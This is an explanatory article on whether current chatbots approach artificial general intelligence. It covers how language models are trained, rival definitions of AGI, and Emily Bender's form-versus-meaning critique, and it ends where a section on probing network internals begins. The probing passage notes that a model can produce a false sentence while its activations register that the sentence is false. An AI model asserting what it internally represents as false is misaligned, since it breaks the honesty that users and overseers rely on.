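# Are current chatbots close to artificial general intelligence? The case of Emily Bender and other critics, and the evidence on both sides

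## What is a chatbot, and what would count as artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that could do most of the mental work people do and learn the rest. There is no agreed test for it. For years the term was used mainly by a small group of researchers. It reached the wider public with chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which converse in ordinary language and by 2026 also write software, search the web and prove theorems. Some researchers and company leaders think these systems are already AGI, or that their successors soon will be. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of the best-known people who disagree. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe what chatbots do as “predicting words from other words”, and in *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write that AGI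 “famously lacks a precise meaning”. How accurate that description of chatbots is depends on how companies build them.

### How companies build a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. The network is in effect a huge mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

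Pretraining gives them useful values. The developer runs the network over an enormous stock of existing text and compares each prediction with the token that really came next. The penalty for a passage, called the loss, is

loss = − Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the passage. Take “The kettle boiled over”, with one token to a word and some invented probabilities. After “The”, the model gives “kettle” a probability of 0.01. After “The kettle” it gives “boiled” 0.2, and after “The kettle boiled” it gives “over” 0.5. With natural logarithms the three penalties are 4.6, 1.6 and 0.7, so the loss is 6.9. Certainty about the right token would have cost nothing. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. If the shift raises the probability of “boiled” to 0.4, the loss falls to 6.2. Developers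 repeat this over trillions of tokens.

The formula contains no term for truth or for the world outside the text, but a network may still have to learn something about both to bring the loss very low. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks good prediction requires a good deal of knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

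To write, the software draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since exam papers list one question after another. A second stage, post-training, turns the model into something that answers. This stage has grown a great deal since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

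One part of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses human ratings. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Raters would then prefer an answer with a score of 2 to one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. The developer next adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the pretrained version.

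Another part of training needs no raters, because a program can check the answer. Suppose the task is to find the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 5. The model writes sixteen solutions, each with its working, and a program compares the last line of each with the known answer, 1. Four match. The update makes the tokens of those four solutions more probable and those of the other twelve less probable. Software tests can check code in the same way, and proof-checking programs can check mathematics. The working that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, dates the chain-of-thought period from September 2024 and places basic RLHF in the period before March 2023.

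The systems of 2026 are therefore not the product of text prediction alone, and several of the arguments about them depend on this. Hanna and Bender's phrase fits pretraining and the form of the output, which is still one token after another, but not the aim of the later stages. Those stages favor an unlikely continuation that passes the check over a likely-looking one that fails, and they may reinforce a solution that no person ever wrote. Musser, writing in September 2026, also describes language models as trained to predict the next word and omits the later stages. Still, post-training adjusts the same network, and a program that confirms a final “1” supplies no information about what the numeral stands for. Someone who thinks that text alone cannot yield understanding can accept everything in the last two paragraphs without changing their mind.

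A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness, which controls what text the model receives and what happens to its output. For example, if the model writes a search command in an agreed format, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this process for many steps with little supervision, and can edit files and run programs, is called an agent.

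This makes it harder to decide what a test of "the AI" should examine. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since companies often do not disclose the inner workings and a bare model would not perform as the product does. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends, awkwardly, on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

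### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase “artificial general intelligence” in a 1997 article on military technology. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) quote his definition in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. It covers systems that “rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed”, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

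AI researchers did not notice this earlier use, and they coined the term again a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the provisional title “Real AI”, which seemed too provocative. Goertzel asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed “Artificial General Intelligence”. (Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the obvious alternative, “strong AI”, partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis of John Searle's about whether a programmed machine really has a mind.

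The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to distinguish such systems from narrow ones such as chess programs, but it came without a threshold for what counts as general. Goertzel has always held that generality is a matter of degree, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others, and he recently told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Most later definitions nonetheless set the threshold at human level.

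### The main definitions

The most abstract definition makes no reference to people. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Marcus Hutter put it in a sentence: “Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.” Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the sentence into mathematics. An agent π acts in an environment μ, receives observations and rewards, and acts again. The environment can be any game or problem that a computer could simulate, with total reward capped at 1. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that the agent can expect there. Its intelligence is then

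Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

summed over all such environments, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. If there were only two, with K of 3 and 5, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score 0.116, and an agent that earned 0.5 and 0.9 would score only 0.091. The reason for the weighting is Occam's razor: Legg and Hutter want agents to do well, on average, when they prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen.

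Their sum is designed to reward breadth. They note that Garry Kasparov would still play formidably if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. But no one can compute K in general, so the score can only be approximated, and the formula sets no threshold for AGI. Even *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which relies on the Legg–Hutter measure, defines AGI by human performance, using median human level on most cognitive tasks as its working definition.

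To specify which people a machine should be compared with, and on which tasks, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify systems by breadth (narrow or general) and by performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To earn a level as a general system, a machine must reach it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel consider two grades of breadth too few and propose five.

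Morris and colleagues also say that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. By their definition, an AGI need not think or understand as people do. Proof that chatbots understand nothing would therefore leave their place on the grid unchanged, and a "Competent" rating would not show that Bender is wrong about understanding.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define AGI as AI that can “match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...”. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and make each worth 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. Each ability's score is capped, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for poor memory, as it might under a definition that requires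 success only at “most” tasks. They exclude physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and say they are measuring human-level rather than “economy-level” AI. Burnell and colleagues set the standard lower still, comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in an older and stricter sense, for a pattern of correlation in test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounts for much of the variation. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in the published test scores of language models. In 19 models with results on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of people. Krakauer says that much of this may only reflect newer models beating older ones at everything. Among models from shorter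 periods, compared on four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in 2023–24 to 64% once models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is at most a hint that abilities have become less correlated.

Another approach focuses on learning. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise favours speed of adaptation, arguing that no finite system could perform well at everything.

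Economic definitions of AGI are based on the value of the work a machine can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. Such definitions are attractive because work has a price, which can be measured. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities that are part of intelligence have no clear market value, and that legal or social barriers may keep a system from ever doing a job it is able to do.

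OpenAI and Microsoft needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived, because under their contract Microsoft would then lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026) traces the changes in the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement of AGI. In April 2026 they dropped the link to AGI, and payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 “independent of OpenAI's technology progress”, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

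The profit figure was a poor test of intelligence because profit depends on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity. A very popular narrow product could pass, and a fully general system that its makers gave away would fail. Hanna and Bender cite the figure as an example of definitions that suit the people who write them, though, as they grant, it was far better defined than the alternatives.

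### One system, several verdicts

Whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, counts as artificial general intelligence depends on the definition used. Stronger models have since replaced it, so the example illustrates the definitions, not the current state of the art. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is what matters and that the chatbots of that year were already general enough. GPT-5 also meets their standard. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, judged in early 2026 that GPT-5's successors still fell short of the stricter standards, so GPT-5 does too.

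| Definition | Verdict on GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | AGI |
| “Emerging AGI” (Morris and colleagues) | Met |
| “Competent AGI” (Morris and colleagues) | Not met |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57% of the way |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not met |
| Goals across all environments (Legg and Hutter) | A score in principle, no pass mark |

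The people in this table could agree on everything GPT-5 can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues show the same problem by placing rival definitions on their own grid. They rate Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI as “Emerging”, Legg's as “Competent” and OpenAI's as “Virtuoso”. The term “AGI” therefore covers everything from performing a little better than an unskilled person to performing in the top 1% of skilled people.

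Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on small differences in wording. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. Its comparison with a well-educated adult comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, but their definition requires all ten abilities, not just “many” tasks. Aguilera Briones did the selecting and scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

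### Three meanings of “close”

Even people who share a definition of AGI can misunderstand each other when they call it close. They may mean that the gap in ability is small. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% two years later, and a straight line through those points reaches 100% before 2030. But both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so all the progress came from other abilities. A system could reach 90% on that scale and still score zero for memory storage.

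Or they may mean that the present method leads to AGI. That would be true if more data, computing power and post-training could eventually fill every gap, however long it took. But if lasting memory needs a different kind of machine, the present method might not take a system beyond 90%. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that some expect a few more years of scaling to be enough, while others think AGI needs fundamentally new approaches.

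Or they may mean that AGI will arrive soon, which could be true even if the present method is not the right one. METR notes that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research, and such systems could in principle find a new approach themselves. A small remaining gap also does not guarantee an early date, since the last part may be the hardest.

Company statements switch between these senses. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, collected two remarks that senior people at OpenAI made within days of each other around the start of September 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that the company had come 80% of the way to AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year. Neither Chen's percentage nor Altman's date can be worked out from the other.

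## Why does Emily Bender say that language models do not understand?

Bender directs her university's master's program in computational linguistics, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). She first argued that language models do not understand in a 2020 paper, two years before ChatGPT, and she still makes the argument in much the same words.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, objected to claims in research papers and the press that language models could “understand” or “comprehend” text. These claims were about models such as Google's BERT and GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. Bender and Koller thought the claims were wrong in principle, not just loosely worded. They argue that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot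 learn its meaning, however much text it gets. By “language model” they mean any system trained only to predict strings, a definition that fits GPT-2 but not the chatbots of 2026.

### Form, intent and meaning

Form is whatever an observer could record of language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. People produce form for a purpose. They want to inform someone, ask for something or just be sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. It concerns something outside language, which may be the physical world but may also be a bank account or an imaginary place. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is a relation between them:

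M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression e to an intent i that it can convey. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i.

A dinner guest who says "It's cold in here" probably wants the host to shut a window. Someone inspecting a wine cellar might say the same words as praise. Both speakers claim that the temperature is low, and linguists call this constant part the conventional or standing meaning, s. A language such as English supplies a relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings. The speaker starts from an intent and picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it. The listener recovers the standing meaning and then works out the intent, using the situation and guesses about the speaker. Bender and Koller do not commit to a theory of what standing meanings are. They require only that one can interpret them against something,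 as one can check whether a room is cold.

M and C are like tables with language in the left column and something other than language in the right. Bender and Koller argue that because text contains only the left column, no amount of it can show which entry on the right belongs to which on the left. They accept that a model can still learn grammar and word similarity from text, because what people mean affects the statistics of what they write. They call this a reflection of meaning, useful but incomplete.

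They also cite research on children, who do not seem to learn a language just by overhearing it. In one study, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another, infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn an object's name when an adult is attending to the object with them, but not when the voice comes from behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about young children but weaker evidence about language models, which learn by a different procedure and from vastly more language than any child hears.

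### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other typed messages over a telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

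O can manage small talk, which needs little more than coherence. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But these words appear in the same kinds of sentence as "nail" and "mango", and B used to answer such sentences with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be quite satisfied, though by Bender and Koller's account A alone gave the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. A useful answer must connect words to real objects and probably needs some invention too. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test at this point.

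Bender and Koller use the story to make two separate claims: that O does not understand, even while A is happy with the replies, and that O would eventually fail to fool A. They support the second claim by arguing that people keep having new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That argument holds only if O must memorize whatever it doesn't understand. O might instead find rules that extend to messages nobody has sent before, and in the story it already has some skill at treating similar words alike. Experiments are needed to find out how far such rules can go.

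A second example uses Java, a common programming language. The meaning of a Java program is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. In the example, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java on the code-sharing site GitHub, but with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It is then asked to run a program that spells words backwards. Given “stop”, it should return “pots”, but the form of the code contains no information about what running a program is. In a similar example in English, a model learns from text and, separately, from unlabeled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and their point is that the tests are unfair because the training lacked the necessary information.

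Colleagues pointed out that GitHub's code includes unit tests, short checks that a program gives the right output for a given input. For example, a line stating that the reverse of “stop” equals “pots” puts the program's correct output into the text. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret unit tests. This condition seems too strong, because ordinary pretraining already penalizes a model for giving “pots” a low probability at that point, and so rewards working out the answer. Bender could still reply that the model has learned to produce the string “pots” but not to interpret it as an output.

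### What GPT-2 produced

To see how O might do, Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2 in December 2019. It answered, “You're not going to get away with this!” They then gave the model more help by adding a story in which Robinson cries out for advice and a survivalist begins to give it, and they printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick, running to the store and later giving the bear all the sticks. In another, the advice is to go back to civilization for a gun. A third recommends holding the sticks overhead, after which “your heart will stop and you will not feel fear”. A fourth includes the hashtag “#YouCanDoIt” and turns into a news item about a small grizzly. The last suggests strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away. The advice was to “just hug it and die” when Crocodile Dundee replaced the survivalist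 in the story.

Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which actions tend to be mentioned near bears and sticks, but had not learned what any of the words meant. They also had it complete “Three plus five equals”. Of the five continuations, four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five) and one gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, “we would argue, any pure LM”.

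Nobody seems to have published a test of the bear prompt on 2026 models, though anyone with a chatbot can try it. A sensible reply would be weak evidence of understanding, because the web is full of advice on bears. Arithmetic is a better test, since a model cannot have seen every sum. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-3, the next model in the series, could already solve mathematics problems like those in school exams. The original GPT-3 was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, although OpenAI also released versions with further training. By 2025 language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proofs of 2026 go well beyond that. Those later systems had a great deal of post-training, so they do not test the claim about "any pure LM". GPT-3 comes much closer to testing it, and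 its results count strongly against the claim.

### The stochastic parrot and its readers

The phrase “stochastic parrot”, in which “stochastic” means involving chance, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others. Much of the paper concerns biased and undocumented training data, but one section addresses the argument about meaning. It describes a language model as a system for “haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms” according to how likely they are to combine, “without any reference to meaning”. “Haphazardly” describes what GPT-2 wrote about bears better than it describes a system that writes working software.

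The 2021 paper also goes further than the octopus paper. It says that a language model's text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt the intent, but a poor reason to rule out a model of the world. A network might build one because doing so improves prediction, and researchers can look for one inside the network.

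Bender and her co-authors argue that generated text reads well, despite having no meaning, because of what readers bring to it. People understand each other by keeping track of what the other person believes, wants and already knows. Even when they read a book by a stranger, they build a partial picture of the author. Bender told El País that readers do this by reflex, so generated text sets off the same process although nobody wrote it. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026) reported her view that companies encourage the illusion by having chatbots write “I” when there is no “I” inside and, in some cases, by showing the moving dots that in a messaging app mean a person is typing.

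This is a good reason to distrust one's own impression of a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot fails to understand, because the same reflex leads people to the right conclusion when they read letters from friends.

Some people in the AI industry have answered that humans are stochastic parrots too, since everybody repeats phrases picked up from others. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender agrees that people reuse phrases but says they do so to communicate, and because the phrases mean something to them. She says that people who judge humans only by their observable output, so that a model can look as good, “devalue what it means to be human”. This objection is partly ethical, and would stand even if people and models produced identical text.

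### How this differs from Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made a related argument in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person answers questions well enough to convince Chinese speakers that they are corresponding with another Chinese speaker. Yet the person understands none of it, so Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs this with Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem of 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would go from definition to definition without learning what any word means. At some point a symbol has to connect with perception, or with interaction with the physical or social world.

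Bender and Koller cite both, but they disagree with Searle about behavior. Searle assumes from the start that the room answers perfectly, so no answer could count against his conclusion. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Searle's argument applies to any computer program, and he did not think that attaching cameras would help, but Bender and Koller accept that a machine could conceivably learn meaning if its training data included the right connections to the world.

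Later versions of the octopus thought experiment drop the prediction that the octopus will make a mistake the islanders notice. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) allows that it may never make one, and asks only whether its signals mean anything apart from how the islanders interpret them. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment raises the same question.

Bender's own update, in the lecture slides *ChatGP-why* (2023), is similar. Bender asks the audience to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and excellent food but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any language but Thai. Could you learn Thai? You might look for a translation of a book you know well, but that uses knowledge from outside the library, and Bender holds that only such strategies work. The example is vivid for anyone who does not read Thai, but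 it has a gap as an argument about networks. It relies on people failing to think of a method, and nobody would have predicted the abilities of a trained network by imagining themselves in its place.

### Does text carry traces of the world?

An early reply to Bender and Koller was that text contains a lot of information about the world because people wrote it to record what they knew. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) says that “learning from language is learning about our world”. For example, programmers write “assert x == 3” in a unit test where they expect it to hold, so the line is evidence that x equals 3 there. Similarly, people say “This cat is the cat that Mary owns” more often when it is true, so the sentence is evidence that the two phrases refer to the same cat.

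Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far an ideal learner could get on evidence of this kind. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. The learner, μ, may ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions it must settle on an internal representation μ(e) for each expression. Another procedure, δ, which cannot consult the oracle, then compares representations. The learner “emulates” the language if, for all valid expressions and contexts,

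⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers yes.

Emulation is possible for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in plain arithmetic. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string that has the same value. If the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, then “2+2” and “1+3” both get the position of “4”, and δ correctly outputs that they are equal. The learner has recovered every equality in arithmetic from text-like evidence, but it still has no link from “4” to four coconuts.

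Learning meaning from form alone can become impossible when the same name can take different values in different places, as variables do in programs and pronouns do in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of tiny languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each language has a function that reports whether a number n is smaller than M. If a learner has asked about every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true", M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. Asking about n = 1,001 would separate those two cases. But if the answer is "true" again, M could still be a larger finite number, however many more values the learner tries.

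The proof supports Bender and Koller less than the paper's title suggests, because it requires perfect performance over an infinite range. Merrill and colleagues note that with an upper limit on n, the learner can find M by repeated halving, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Without that limit, a person who could run the function on chosen values but could not look up M would fail too, so the obstacle here is finite evidence, not the lack of eyes or hands. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code.

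More recent evidence concerns how much of the world's structure text preserves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which describes a “Statistician Octopus”, reports that language models' representations of words map onto the representations that vision models form from images, accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from the text representations alone. Bender and Koller had said that O, shown a set of objects, could not pick out the one that a word refers to. If the mapping holds up, O would have a fair chance of picking out the coconut once it was given images. Bender and Koller have already answered findings of this sort by arguing that similarity between words is “only a weak reflection of actual meaning”.

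### Could meaning lie in the relations between concepts?

Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), instead dispute the definition of meaning. They argue that the important part of meaning is how concepts relate to one another, not a link to things. Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. For example, a country could make its postage stamps of clear glass, make them microscopic or larger than a house, or sell and track them entirely online. They would still be stamps because of how they relate to letters, payment and delivery. Similarly, force, mass and acceleration get much of their meaning from one another through f = m·a. If a model has learned from text that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered, then on this theory it already has part of the meaning of “stamp”, even though it has never seen one.

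*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theory has traditionally required sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, as well as a map of which words are alike. A model that has the concept should infer that if the letter burns, the stamp on it probably burns too. The reply is easier to test than most in this debate because people can examine which inferences a model draws.

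*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) responds to Piantadosi and Hill's strongest case, the logical words. The word “and”, for example, does not refer to an object. By many accounts, its meaning consists of a few rules. From A and B separately, one may infer “A and B”, and from “A and B” one may infer either part. A language model can follow these rules in text, but the paper maintains that “and” in a model's output still means nothing. Whether readers accept this will depend on whether they think the rules are all there is to the meaning of “and” or that meaning requires a speaker who means something.

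Words can also get their meaning through other people. Most English speakers can talk about Aristotle, though none of them has met him. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* summarizes the standard view, due to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that speakers can do this because they belong to a community in which experts, or a chain of earlier speakers, connect the name to the man. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the connection. But Kripke thought that each new user of a name must intend to use it as the previous one did. If models have no intentions, they can't inherit the connection this way, so the argument again depends on communicative intent.

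Bender and Koller expected some readers to object to their definition of “meaning.” They answered that they had made it as general as they could, and that a definition with no link to anything outside language leaves out what language is for. However, *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that this definition by itself rules out understanding in systems that handle only form. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the parrot argument works only if meaning depends on reference and on speakers' intentions, and lists respectable theories on which it does not.

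### What changes when training includes more than text?

The premise that models learn only from form was true of GPT-2 but is no longer true of leading chatbots. Their developers also use human ratings, checked solutions and, as Keller and Eisenmann explain, images and sound converted into tokens. Bender and Koller had said that their argument would not cover such systems. They wrote that a machine might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from dialogue that includes signs of whether the listener understood, and called this an “exciting avenue of research”.

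Running code, captioned pictures and human ratings supply different amounts of the information about meaning that Bender and Koller say text alone lacks. Running code supplies much of it, because they define the meaning of a program as its mapping from inputs to outputs, and every execution reveals one such pair. A model that trains on the results of programs it wrote is no longer in the position of the model in their Java example. Captioned pictures connect "coconut" with how coconuts look, but not with how much they weigh or what people want them for. Human ratings supply the least, because a rater's preference is only weak evidence that communication succeeded.

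Bender has not changed her conclusion. She told El País in February 2026 that language models only manipulate form. She is aware of the later stages of training, since she mentions in an interview with El Español the people whom companies hire to write dialogues and possible answers. She treats their work as another reason the output sounds human, and says there is still no mind behind it. Her argument has shifted since 2020, when it rested on a lack of information in the data, a problem that better data could in principle fix. The claim that there is no mind behind the text is not about data, so it needs separate support.

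*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues in a footnote that steering a model toward a style or topic is not the same as giving it communicative intent. It proposes telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. Accountability matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot's answer, but it gives odd results as a test of intent. A three-year-old asking for juice has an intent but is accountable for very little, and a company could accept legal liability for its chatbot without changing the model at all.

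### A definition and a prediction

Merrill and colleagues noticed that Bender and Koller had made two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is that a system without links to things in the world does not understand, which follows almost immediately if meaning is such a link. The second is that the system could not even emulate understanding. Much of the dispute since 2020 comes from people attacking one of these claims and defending the other.

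The prediction has held up poorly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the argument to cover GPT-4 and Claude 3 as well as GPT-2, and to imply that harder questions must expose the octopus. Current models still make mistakes, some of them strange, but asking for three plus five no longer distinguishes them from a writer who understands. Defenders can fairly reply that today's systems draw on more than text, so their success does not refute a prediction about text alone. But the prediction then has little bearing on the products that people use.

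Bender and Koller said GPT-2 gave hopeless advice about the bear because it did not know what the words meant. If bad answers are evidence that a model does not know what words mean, good answers to new questions should be at least some evidence that it does. They already resisted this step in 2020. They conceded that accurate machine translation learned from separate collections of text in each language would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that the lesson might instead be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Because they can always give this reply, no success can count against their view. Bender and Inie (2026) openly take this position in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, writing that even the most flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system "intelligent".

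No advance since GPT-2 could therefore have refuted the definition. Some philosophers support it, and it captures a real difference between a chatbot and a friend who wants you to know something. But it no longer predicts what the systems will be able to do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) sensibly keeps one part of the parrot comparison, that models produce sentences without being bound by their truth, but argues that the rest no longer applies to models trained to reason step by step. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) is more critical, calling the parrot label “an insult to people's intelligence”.

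In her 2023 slides, Bender says people ask her how it feels now that her predictions in the parrot paper have come true. She answers, “Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!” That is a fair description of what the paper said about harms, such as easily produced synthetic text helping extremists to recruit, but the sentence about “any pure LM” and three plus five was a prediction.

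## Does anything inside a language model resemble understanding?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that a language model's text is not based on any model of the world. Researchers can test this claim by looking inside the network. They have better access to it than neuroscientists have to a brain, because they can record every number it computes, change some of those numbers and run it again. They have found that networks trained only on sequences sometimes build a usable model of what the sequences describe. Whether this happens depends heavily on the training data, and even a good internal model does not guarantee good behavior.

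### Reading and editing a network

Each layer of a language model revises a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. Researchers check whether the activations contain a piece of information by training a small separate classifier, called a probe, on examples with known answers and then testing it on new ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that Bürger and colleagues trained on true and false statements. The probe distinguished plain truths from plain falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. A model can therefore produce a false sentence even when its activations contain the information that the sentence is false.

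Probes can mislead. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. The network may also contain information it doesn't use. To test for use, researchers edit the activations until the probe's result changes, then let the network continue running. If the network's output changes to match, it was using the information.

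### The Othello experiment

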